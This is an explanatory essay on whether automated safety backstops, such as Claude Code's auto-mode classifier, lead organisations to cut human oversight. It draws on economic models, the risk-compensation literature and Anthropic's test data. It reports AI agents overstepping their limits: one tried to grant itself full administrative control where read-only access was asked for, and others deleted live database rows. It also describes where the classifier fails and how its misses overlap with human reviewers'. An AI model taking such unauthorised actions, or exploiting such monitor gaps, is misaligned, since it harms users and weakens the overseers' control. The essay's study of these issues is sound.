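# Do automated safety backstops reduce investment in human oversight?

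## What a backstop is and how it can change human oversight

A software company employs forty people to review changes to its code before release. It adds an automatic filter that blocks dangerous changes, and the filter works well. The company must now set next year's budget for reviewers.

An automated safety backstop is a machine filter, monitor or shutdown mechanism that acts when the main safeguard has missed something. Here, the main safeguard is human reviewers. Whether a company ends up safer with a backstop depends partly on how well it works, how many reviewers the company keeps, how closely they still check, and how everyone else's behavior changes once it is in place. Researchers were already writing about this in the early 1980s, mostly about factories and cockpits. The same question now arises for AI systems, which increasingly both do the work and check it.

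### Backstops and the people they supplement

A filter blocks an action before it does harm. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one used in Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. This filter is a classifier that checks each action the agent is about to take and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

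A monitor alerts a person without intervening in the action. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warning system that alerts overseers when key measures go out of bounds.

A shutdown mechanism halts the whole system. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control, that when things go wrong within seconds, as in a pressurised-water reactor, the response has to be automatic. The "stop" button in the European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act is only partly a backstop in this sense, because a person has to notice that something is wrong and press the button before the machine stops.

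Backstops differ greatly in how much work they leave for people. A filter can run for months unattended, but an alert can't prevent anything unless someone reads it.

Human oversight capacity is the number, skill, time, information and authority of the people who can detect and stop errors. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* covers some of these parts, requiring organisations that use high-risk AI systems to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". A company can cut any one part without changing the others. It could keep all forty reviewers but give each of them twice as many changes to read, or let them flag a change but not hold up a release. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight without the authority to stop errors creates an illusion of control, because people are responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

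Measuring how well a human or machine checker performs requires both its detection rate (the share of real errors it catches) and its false-alarm rate (the share of sound cases it wrongly flags). A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate but also flags every sound case.

### Four effects that are easy to confuse

Displacement is a fall in spending on human oversight caused by the arrival or improvement of a backstop. Economists call it crowding out. It would show up in the accounts as a fall in posts, hours per case or training money relative to the workload. Headcount alone can mislead. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give an example from academic reviewing that is unrelated to filters. Between 2024 and 2025, the machine-learning conference ICLR increased its number of area chairs, who weigh up reviewers' reports, by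 31.9 percent. Submissions grew by 59.8 percent, so the load per chair rose from 11.6 papers to 14.1. A fall in spending per case doesn't prove displacement either, because budgets shrink for many reasons. Comparison with similar teams that did not get the filter helps to rule out those other reasons.

Displacement can be a considered decision. In Gan and Gan's formal model, managers foresee the loss of expertise and still choose to pay for less skill, so a small reserve of expertise "need not reflect complacency".

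Risk compensation means using a system more dangerously because it has become safer. The idea became well known through economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of the 1966 rules that required American carmakers to install seat belts and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the devices, but Peltzman found no such reduction. He argued that better-protected drivers drove more recklessly, and that extra deaths among pedestrians and others outside the car offset the lives saved inside it.

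Other researchers soon disputed this. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) called the conclusions unwarranted and pointed to data Peltzman had not considered, which showed that the standards did reduce deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some reckless driving in response to the safety devices, but their engineering benefit seemed to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no sign of the effect.

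Support came later from Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, who credit the original idea to a 1970 paper by Lave and Weber. They studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They took this as a sign that drivers had traded the added safety for quicker trips. The inference looks shaky. The sample included only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Airbags also don't prevent collisions, so drivers who grew reckless because of them should have had more collisions, but the study found no significant change.

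Peltzman has since called the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work". In the same interview, Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he maintained that critics accept the basic theory and argue only about the size of the response. Robertson, however, did not accept the theory. Size is still the right thing to argue about, and it probably varies a great deal between settings. The effect should be largest where fear of an accident had been holding people well short of what they wanted to do, because only there do people have much restraint to relax.

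At the software company, evidence of risk compensation would be programmers submitting more changes, larger changes, and more changes to systems that nobody used to touch just before a weekend. Anthropic found that business customers who adopted the classifier shipped about 25 percent more code changes, and that the agent worked for longer without interruption. These customers used the agent more, but whether they used it more dangerously depends on what the additional changes do, which a count of changes doesn't measure.

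Complacency is reduced attention by overseers who keep their jobs but trust the machine. It doesn't show up in the budget, because staffing stays the same. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, found that complacency sets in when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it. One way to detect it is to give reviewers errors that the filter has passed as safe, with the filter's verdict shown on half of them and hidden on a matched half. If reviewers catch eight in ten errors when the verdict is hidden but two in ten when it is shown, they can still spot the errors but have stopped using that skill when they see the filter's verdict.

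Even accident investigators and engineers can disagree about which effect they are seeing. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety operator, whose job was to take over from the car, was watching a television show on a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the operator's inattention to automation complacency. *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, by Morris, Maddalon and Miner, argues instead that the operator had come to feel insured by the car's good record and had shifted the risk onto it, which is much closer to risk compensation. The first explanation suggests redesigning the job to make it less dull, while the second suggests correcting operators' false sense of insurance about the car.

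Skill loss is a decline in people's unaided ability because the machine does the work that kept them in practice. Detecting it requires testing people without the machine, repeatedly over months or years, on fresh cases. A colonoscopy study at several centres, cited by Gan and Gan, came close to such a test. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of procedures before AI assistance was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in effort or in the mix of patients could account for some of the drop.

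### Why a good filter makes good reviewers look expensive

Suppose that 100 errors a year reach the company's reviewers, who catch 80. The company then installs a filter that catches 90 of every 100 errors. If the 10 it misses are as easy for a person to spot as any others, the reviewers will still catch 80 percent of them, or 8, and 2 will get through.

The reviewers used to prevent 80 errors and now prevent 8 that the filter would have missed. Their measured value has fallen tenfold, although they are as good at catching errors as before. Putting them ahead of the filter would not change this, because they would catch 80 errors first but dismissing them would still let through only 8 more. If the forty reviewers cost $4 million a year, the cost per error prevented has risen from $50,000 to $500,000.

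Now suppose the company halves the team, and the team's detection rate also halves, to 40 percent. On ordinary days, when the filter is working, managers see what looks like a modest increase, from 2 errors in 100 getting through to 6. If the filter stops working, 60 get through, compared with 20 under the full team.

Safeguards that interact this way are substitutes, meaning that improving one makes further investment in the other less valuable. Training that raised the reviewers' detection rate from 80 to 90 percent would have prevented 10 more errors before the filter was added, but would prevent only 1 more now. Two safeguards are complements if improving one makes further investment in the other more valuable. A monitor can complement human review by listing suspicious changes for reviewers to check. If a reviewer finds two errors a month reading changes at random and six using the list,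 the monitor triples the value of hiring another reviewer, at least until the team reaches the end of the list.

So buying safety software could either raise or lower what an organisation spends on human oversight. Gan and Gan accept that some tools make expert interpretation more valuable. They propose that an organisation find out whether its own tool does this by testing people of differing skill with and without it. If the tool helps the skilled people more, then the tool and human skill are probably complements.

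The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that people and the automated check make errors independently. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses the same arithmetic to defend imperfect AI checks: a person who spots 80 percent of laboratory hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70 percent would together miss only 6 percent. But Radpour adds that the most dangerous situation is when their errors become correlated, for instance because people defer to the machine's wrong answers. In the company's case, if the 10 errors that slip past the filter are subtle ones that also fool people, the reviewers might catch only 2 of them. Cutting the team then makes little difference on ordinary days, but the company is already letting through 8 errors a year where it expected 2, and it may not know.

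### The reversal of roles

At first, people do the checking and an automated filter serves as the backstop, catching what they miss. Because the filter is fast, cheap to run, and seldom wrong, it gradually takes over the routine cases. People then become the backstop, handling the cases the filter cannot settle and doing all the checking whenever it breaks down.

Claude Code made this change in the summer of 2026. In its manual mode, the agent asks the user to approve its actions. Since August 14, a classifier has made those decisions by default in new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. Users go back to approving actions only after the classifier blocks three in a row or twenty in a session, when the software "falls back to manual approvals". Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

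*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) describes the same arrangement elsewhere. AI writes about three-quarters of the new code at Google, and engineers approve it and must step in when it is wrong. Waymo's driverless cars call a remote specialist when the road ahead is ambiguous. People matter most when a task reaches the limits of what the machine can do, which happens less often as the machine improves. Singh and colleagues frame the firm's problem as deciding how much human skill to keep in reserve for these increasingly rare cases.

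Bainbridge pointed out that operators who take over from an automatic plant need more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong, but have had less practice. They also lack a feel for the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop one, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never have those skills.

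The human reserve is the oversight ability that people would still have if the automated check stopped working. On the day the company installs its filter, the human reserve is 80 errors in 100, because the reviewers could still catch that many on their own, even if they now seem to contribute little. Nobody observes the reserve while the filter is running, so it can fall unreported for years. A detection floor is meant to keep it from falling too far by requiring that people be able to catch at least a stated share of errors, such as half, without the filter.

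### Three positions

One view is that backstops displace human capacity, because organisations with a good filter employ fewer or less practised people and discover the loss when the filter fails. A second view is that backstops rightly replace human checks that were often poor to begin with. Anthropic argues this for Claude Code, having found in a controlled test that its classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. The third view is that backstops increase the need for human capacity, because the people who remain face the hardest cases with the least practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

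Organisations could spend less on human oversight, as the displacement view predicts, even when they need to spend more, as Bainbridge argues. That would be the worst outcome. The sharper disagreement is with those who think replacing human oversight is an improvement. Who is right depends mostly on the particular system: how often the backstop fails, whether anyone would notice, whether people could catch the errors it misses, and whether they could rebuild lost skills quickly enough in an emergency. Whichever view is right, a company that bears only part of the harm from missed errors has less reason to keep human oversight in reserve.

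## The case that better backstops lower spending on people

The argument that better backstops reduce spending on people is stronger when it does not rely on managers forgetting what their reviewers are for. An organisation could know exactly how fast its people's skills fade, how often its filter will break down and what each missed error will cost, and bear all of that cost itself, yet still choose to let its reviewers' skills decline. Economic models from 2025 and 2026 reach this conclusion in two ways: a good checker makes human skill less valuable, and a machine that is almost always right makes it more expensive to pay people to stay attentive.

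### What a unit of skill is worth

Gan and Gan model the budget decision. In their model, a piece of work either contains a particular kind of error or doesn't, and the organisation has only noisy evidence about whether it does. The evidence comes from elementary tests that anyone could run, the trained skill of the organisation's people, and the automated checker. These sources are independent, so their strengths add up. The organisation flags work when the combined evidence passes a threshold, set so that it wrongly flags 5 percent of sound work.

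Write K for human skill and G for the strength of the checker, and give the elementary tests a strength of 0.25. The share of errors caught is then

Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. When the checker breaks down, G drops to zero.

Skill fades without practice. Each period, the organisation keeps 85 percent of its previous skill and adds what it gains from practice and training. Practice reduces output because people do by hand some of the work that the machine would do faster. Training costs money directly.

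With a weak checker (G = 2.25), raising skill from 0 to 1 lifts detection from 47.5 to 58.9 percent, which is about 11 more errors caught in every hundred. With a strong checker (G = 16), the same skill lifts detection from 99.1 to 99.4 percent, or about a quarter of one error. Gan and Gan's result rests on this pattern, which they write as

∂²m / ∂K ∂G > 0

where m is the probability of missing an error while the checker works. More skill always lowers m. The condition means that it lowers m by less when the checker is stronger.

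During a breakdown, that first unit of skill raises detection from 12.6 to 29.9 percent in both organisations. But the organisation has to pay for skill all the time, and in Gan and Gan's example the checker is down only a fifth of the time. Averaged over the long run, the first unit raises the number of errors caught per hundred by 12.6 with the weak checker and by 3.7 with the strong one. Training that was only just worth its cost with the weak checker is therefore no longer worth it after a switch to the strong one.

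The argument holds only if people add something while the checker is working. If they mattered only when it broke down, as in the model by Singh and colleagues, making the checker more accurate would not by itself make their skill less valuable, though making it break down less often would.

### A simulated breakdown

Gan and Gan solve the model for three organisations that differ only in the strength of their checkers. Each bears the full harm from its missed errors. Missing every error would cost 6 units a period, while keeping all routine work for practice costs 0.5. On average, a checker's breakdowns last about eight periods, and it works for about 33 periods between them. The figures below start after the checker has worked normally for a long time.

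| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Strongest checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Human skill (K) | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught, checker working | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| After 1 period of breakdown | 75.6% | 56.7% | 36.2% |
| After 5 periods | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| After 10 periods | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

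Moving from the weakest checker to the strongest raises detection in normal times from 86.8 to 99.3 percent. It also lowers detection at the start of a breakdown from 75.0 to 21.5 percent, not far above the 12.6 percent that people with no specific training would manage.

The organisation with the strongest checker has stopped practice entirely but still runs a small training programme, because the first few units of training are cheaper than practice. It could therefore truthfully tell an auditor that it still trains its reviewers.

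Recovery is fairly quick. The gap between the strongest and weakest checkers shrinks from 53 points to 6 within ten periods, because the organisation starts rebuilding skill as soon as the checker fails. This is partly due to the assumption that new training takes effect in the next period. The periods also have no fixed length, so the organisation could be exposed for a couple of months if each period is a week, or for two and a half years if each is three months.

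The 21.5 percent is also a worst case, since it follows an unusually long spell without trouble. On average over many simulated breakdowns, the same organisation catches 28.2 percent of errors in the first period. It can also improve detection immediately by tolerating more false alarms. If it accepts them on 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent, detection at the start of the worst-case breakdown rises from 21.5 to 50.6 percent.

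A well-informed organisation would accept this weakness because it does better overall. Over the long run, including breakdowns, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. About 200 of every 1,000 errors occur during breakdowns. The organisation with the strongest checker misses about 83 of those and only about 5 of the other 800, while the one with the weakest misses 46 and 104. When the organisations start with the same skill, the combined cost of harm, practice and training is 0.701 per period with the strongest checker and 1.835 with the weakest.

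This result therefore does not depend on misplaced trust. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models people who decide how much effort to put into each project alongside an AI system. If they judge the AI accurately, a more capable system always improves joint performance. Performance can fall only if they overrate the AI and cut their own effort too far. Gan and Gan's organisation does not overrate anything, and its average performance improves, as Qi and Wang would predict. The harm occurs only during breakdowns.

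The finding that organisations with stronger checkers miss fewer errors on average depends on errors arriving at the same rate whether or not the checker is working. Gan and Gan note that a single system change could both disable the checker and introduce new errors. If each organisation kept the same skill as before, errors would have to be a little under three times as frequent during breakdowns for the one with the strongest checker to miss as many overall as the one with the weakest. That seems plausible for software, where a faulty update can easily disable the checker and add errors at the same time. An organisation would keep more skill to allow for this, but only if it expected errors to cluster during breakdowns.

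### Where the result fails

A better automated checker can make human skill more valuable, rather than less, when an organisation tolerates very few false alarms. If the organisation may wrongly flag only 1 percent of sound work, weak evidence almost never passes the threshold, and a little more evidence from either the checker or human reviewers achieves little. Once the evidence gets close to the threshold, each addition makes more difference. Over that range, the checker and human skill are complements.

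In Gan and Gan's model, a better checker lowers investment in skill whenever the checker and the elementary tests together catch at least half of all errors, however strict the limit on false alarms. Below that level of detection, exceptions arise only if the permitted false-alarm rate is under 2.28 percent. At a 1 percent limit, they arise where the organisation catches between 3.9 and 28.5 percent of errors. Backstops that catch so few errors are weak, so the exceptions matter little for the effective ones that people worry about.

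A more serious exception is a tool that helps skilled people more than novices. The model leaves this out because it adds the strength of human and machine evidence, so the checker contributes the same amount whoever uses it. Adding the two is also wrong if people and the machine tend to miss the same errors.

A filter that silently blocks bad changes gives an expert little to interpret, so it probably fits the model better than a monitor that lists suspicious changes for people to check.

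### When someone else bears the cost

The example so far assumes that the organisation bears all the harm from the errors it misses. But a company whose filter lets through a security flaw may bear only the cost of repairs and lost business, while its customers bear the harm from stolen data. Gan and Gan rerun the example with the middle checker for an organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm. This organisation maintains a skill level of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and at the start of a breakdown it catches 23 percent of errors instead of 50 percent.

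If it bears less than 3.4 percent of the harm, it never invests in skill, even during a breakdown. This cut-off exists because the first unit of training has a real cost in the model. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), which models firms that own AI agents, instead treats the first unit of verification as almost free. An owner facing any diversion by its agent then always buys some verification, though not necessarily enough. Real reviewing teams are probably closer to Gan and Gan's model, since someone has to recruit and train the first reviewer before that person catches anything.

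Liability would help the organisation that bears 30 percent of the harm, but not the one with the strongest checker, because that organisation already bears all of the harm. It still catches only 21.5 percent of errors when the checker first fails. De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, compare liability for AI developers with liability for the businesses that operate AI, and find that operator liability can be desirable only if it leads operators to monitor their systems.

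Sometimes the same organisation bears the loss, but only after the manager who made the decision has left. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) study a decision-maker who chooses how much of a worker's job to hand to AI. Output rises sharply at first, then falls as the worker's skill erodes, sometimes to below its original level. A decision-maker who foresees this may still go ahead because the gains come well before the losses.

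The trap arises when the person deciding how much to use AI has a shorter horizon than the person whose skill is at stake. In Caosun and Aral's example, a manager who expects to stay three years hands 26 percent of the work to AI, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14 percent. The worker ends up with 75 percent of their potential skill instead of 86. If the gap in horizons is wide enough, the worker can be worse off over a lifetime than without AI. Workers who choose for themselves never fall into the trap, because they can decline to use the tool. Although the trap directly concerns the worker's welfare rather than safety, the same short horizon would lead a manager to let a reviewing team deteriorate.

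*The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the idea to whole organisations. In its simulations without apprenticeships, the savings a manager sees from AI are more than ten times the measurable cost of lost adaptability. The paper says the manager "is not mistaken", because no existing account records the rest of the loss. Gan and Gan assume more foresight, since their organisation weighs the loss of skill and accepts it. The paper's picture is more believable for most budget meetings, where a manager can read every available figure correctly and still lack the most important one, the unrecorded loss.

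### Why paying for accuracy stops working

Reviewers' skill helps only if they use it. Careful reviewing is tiring, and a manager can't easily see how carefully someone is reviewing, so a company may pay reviewers for results. In 2025, the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon identified a problem with paying for results that they call the human-AI contracting paradox. As the machine becomes more reliable, it costs more to keep a person alert to its mistakes.

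The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose the machine is wrong with probability p. A reviewer who puts in effort e catches the mistake with probability q(e), at a personal cost of c(e). The final result is correct with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e))

and the reviewer earns a bonus b whenever it is. A little more effort raises the chance of a correct result by p × q′(e), where q′(e) is the extra chance of catching a mistake if there is one. It costs the reviewer c′(e). The reviewer goes on adding effort until the extra reward only just covers the extra cost, so b × p × q′(e) = c′(e), and therefore

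b = c′(e) / (p × q′(e)).

The error rate is on the bottom of the fraction, so the bonus grows without limit as errors become rare.

Suppose that reading a code change carefully, instead of just approving it, takes $2 worth of a reviewer's effort and raises the chance of catching an error by 80 percentage points. If the machine is wrong 10 percent of the time, the bonus for a correct result has to be at least 2 / (0.1 × 0.8), or $25, to make the effort worthwhile. If the machine is wrong 0.1 percent of the time, the bonus has to be at least $2,500. The company pays the bonus on nearly every change, because nearly every change is correct. For 10,000 changes a year, total bonuses rise from roughly $250,000 to $25 million, while the reviewers' effort is worth $20,000 in both cases. The rest of the money rewards reviewers for results that would have been right anyway.

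Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that this happens with any payment that rises linearly with accuracy. Random spot checks don't prevent it, because most of the work a manager checks was correct before the reviewer saw it. They also prove that more elaborate payments based on accuracy must grow without limit, but the minimum growth they establish is much slower. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, it is proportional to the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the error rate. As the error rate falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, 1/p rises a hundredfold while its logarithm only triples.

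Their general proof also assumes that a single payment rule has to work at every error rate. A company that knows its machine errs once in a thousand changes could instead pay a $4,450 bonus for each batch of a thousand changes in which no error gets through. A careful reviewer would earn the bonus 82 percent of the time and a careless one 37 percent, a difference just large enough to make careful reading worthwhile. This would cost the company less than $4 per change instead of $2,500.

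Batch bonuses have drawbacks. The company must eventually discover every missed error, the batches have to get longer as the machine improves, and a reviewer who learns that they missed an early error has no reason to read the rest of the batch. Fines would be cheaper than bonuses, since a careful reviewer would seldom pay one, but the model rules out negative pay, and few employers could charge a reviewer $2,500 for a mistake. Losing a job or a professional licence can work like a large fine. Incentive collapse is therefore a much weaker result about rewarding people for results in general than about paying them item by item, where it is strong.

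Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people ease off. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. But people also gave the predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. A pure free-rider would simply copy the AI, so the participants relied on their own judgment more than the theory assumes.

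The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarising Bastani and Cachon's work, lists three ways a company can respond to the paradox: delay adopting the better AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Relying on the AI entirely displaces human oversight. The other two options keep people involved but give up some of the AI's quality, which becomes harder to justify to customers as the AI improves.

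A company could also redesign the job. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models AI that makes all work easier but helps most with work that is just good enough. In this model, careful work always succeeds and casual work succeeds with probability q. To make careful work worthwhile for the worker, the company must pay a wage for success of at least the extra effort cost of careful work divided by 1 − q.

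Suppose careful work costs a worker $10 of effort, casual work costs $6, and casual work succeeds 80 percent of the time. To make careful work worthwhile for the worker, the wage must be at least $4 / 0.2, or $20. If AI cuts the costs to $9 and $3, both kinds of work become easier, but the gap between them grows to $6 and the wage must rise to $30. Some firms respond by no longer paying for judgment and verification, and offer narrower, low-paid jobs instead. They may do so even when the careful job would create more total value. In a reviewing team, headcount could stay the same while pay, skill and authority fell.

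### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Yin and colleagues propose a remedy that makes the reviewer's reward independent of how often the machine fails. The company plants errors in a small share of tasks and pays a bonus only for catching those. Since reviewers don't know which tasks contain a planted error, they have a reason to read every task.

If the software company planted errors in 5 percent of changes, it would have to pay a bonus of 2 / (0.05 × 0.8), or $50, for each one caught. Reviewers would catch four in five, so the company would pay an average of $2 per change, which equals the cost of the reviewers' effort. The bonus would no longer depend on the machine's error rate. Making the planted errors would add another $2 per change if each cost $40, and reviewers would spend a twentieth of their time on work with no other use.

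Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on data-labelling tasks, where it reduced the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80 percent on survey data and 70 percent on protein data. The labellers were simulations programmed to respond to bonuses as the theory predicts. The savings therefore show that the scheme works if people behave that way, but not whether they do, which a manager would most want to know.

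Planting errors fails completely as a check if reviewers can recognise the planted ones without reading carefully, because they then have no reason to read anything else. Partial recognition does less harm. In a simulation where labellers thought an ordinary task was 20 percent less likely to be planted than the planting rate implied, the scheme still beat the alternatives. The machine's own past mistakes make the most convincing plants, but there are few of these if the machine rarely errs, and mistakes made by an older version may look nothing like those of the current one.

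Planted errors can make it affordable to keep reviewers attentive, but even a perfect payment scheme doesn't solve the first problem, which is that real errors cost more to catch as they become rarer. At $4 per change, each real error caught costs $50 if the machine errs 10 percent of the time and $5,000 if it errs 0.1 percent of the time. Unless a missed error costs more than that, or the company highly values having practised reviewers during a breakdown, it will sensibly stop paying for review.

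### How much depends on the chosen numbers

The main objection is that this whole case consists of models whose inventors picked the numbers. Gan and Gan describe theirs as illustrative, and no organisation has been observed going from 75.0 to 21.5 percent. Gan and Gan point out that none of the real-world evidence they review isolates the mechanism.

The objection is stronger against the size of the effect than against its direction. Gan and Gan prove that, in a two-period version of the decision, a better checker never raises investment in skill if their condition on skill and checking holds. The proof doesn't depend on the costs or breakdown rates in the example, but it leaves open whether the fall in skill is large enough to matter.

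How fast skill fades probably matters most. Gan and Gan assume a loss of 15 percent per period. If the loss were 5 percent and the organisation with the strongest checker kept up the same small amount of training, its skill would settle at three times the level, and it would catch about 36 percent of errors at the start of a breakdown instead of 21.5. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) uses a separate model of workers and AI assistance, in which AI can cause a lasting fall in productivity only if skill fades fast enough. When skill hardly fades, workers drift towards the highest skill level and the fall disappears. If reviewers could still spot errors after a year away, the displacement argument would be seriously weakened.

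The cost of keeping skill alive matters almost as much, and it may rise as the machine improves. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people who learn only from cases in which the AI fails. To keep their skill constant, they must work at least this share of cases themselves:

γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the rate of learning and γ is the rate of forgetting. If learning and forgetting are equally fast, the share is 91 percent when the AI fails in one case in ten, and 99.9 percent when it fails in one case in a thousand. Keeping people skilled then means hardly using the machine.

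If people also learn from checking correct output, and learn half as much from a correct case as from a failure, the required share is about 65 percent at the higher failure rate and 67 percent at the lower one, so the machine's improvement makes almost no difference. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether reviewing correct work teaches people anything, which could easily vary from one job to another. Cheap simulated exercises would weaken the argument further, because an organisation could keep its people skilled without giving up the machine's speed.

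The length of each breakdown also matters, and an uptime figure doesn't show it. Gan and Gan compare checkers that are all down 20 percent of the time but whose breakdowns differ in length. If the checker's state in one period has no bearing on the next, the first unit of skill has a long-run benefit of 2.46 whether or not the checker is currently working. If breakdowns are long, the benefit is 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. Long breakdowns therefore give the organisation less reason to build skill before a failure and more reason to rebuild it quickly afterwards.

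The argument about pay depends on how closely reviewers' rewards follow measured accuracy. Many reviewers earn a salary and care about doing the job properly, and the bonus formula leaves out both. The Wharton summary claims that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but it offers no measurements. A company whose reviewers take pride in their work could avoid incentive collapse for a long time. But if its forty reviewers found only one error a year, it would still have to justify their cost to its finance department.

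## The case that replacing human checks is an improvement

Some people would side with the finance department. They argue that much human checking was poor to begin with, so an organisation becomes safer when it moves money from people to a better automatic check. On this view, a smaller oversight staff matters only if the people who left would have caught something the machine now misses.

The argument depends on how good the human check was. The software company's forty reviewers caught 80 of every 100 errors before the company added the filter, so it had a lot to lose by letting their skills decline. It would have had very little to lose if they had caught only 14. In Gan and Gan's simulation, even the organisation that stopped all practice caught 21.5 percent of errors when its checker first failed.

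### People who approve almost everything

Writing for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) argues in *Running auto mode in production* that asking Claude Code's users to approve each action becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or several run at once. Auto mode avoids this by having a classifier decide instead. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent that had to set up read-only access to billing tried to grant full administrative control, and the classifier blocked it.

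Anthropic says the classifier is safer than a typical user, as well as faster, and it commissioned an experiment to test this. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

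The testers blocked the command 13.6 percent of the time, whereas the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' rate also fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. Older research on permission prompts, which *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reviews, likewise found that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly.

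Anthropic also published enough detail to work out how often the testers and the classifier missed the same command:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, the two together would have blocked 943 commands instead of the classifier's 937, raising detection from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Because of this overlap, which Radpour warns about, the human check adds even less as a second layer than one would expect from its 13.6 percent detection rate.

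The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose customer database is at stake would probably read more carefully. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch less than half as many as the classifier.

A more serious limitation is that the commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed about nine of them (17 percent), though with so few cases the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions, so its detection rate did not come from blocking everything.

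In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. Users are better placed to judge what they agreed to, because they know what they meant. Some of the 52 cases were in the sample because an employee had refused the action. Anthropic accepts that for someone who carefully reviews every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

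### How many users were reviewing carefully

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is little evidence of careless review, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent if 97 in 100 requests were harmless. Anthropic contrasts it with the agent's plans for a whole task, which users reject 39 percent of the time. The contrast shows that the same users will reject something they can judge. It is weaker evidence about whether they can spot danger, since people can reject a plan simply because they want a different design.

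Better evidence comes from users who had stopped reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For those users, the classifier adds a check where there was none. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found a similar pattern outside Anthropic. It examines 290 reports of agents harming files, and weak user review contributed to the harm in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. These reports can't show how much harm careful users prevented, because people seldom report accidents that didn't happen.

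Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions using manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4 percent. Although it used real sessions, this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. It also covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and an AI model graded the harm.

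The difference could come entirely from how many sessions were flagged. Suppose each mode had 10 seriously harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto ones. The seriously harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto, even though the harm was identical. Anthropic would need to publish the rate among all sessions to rule this out.

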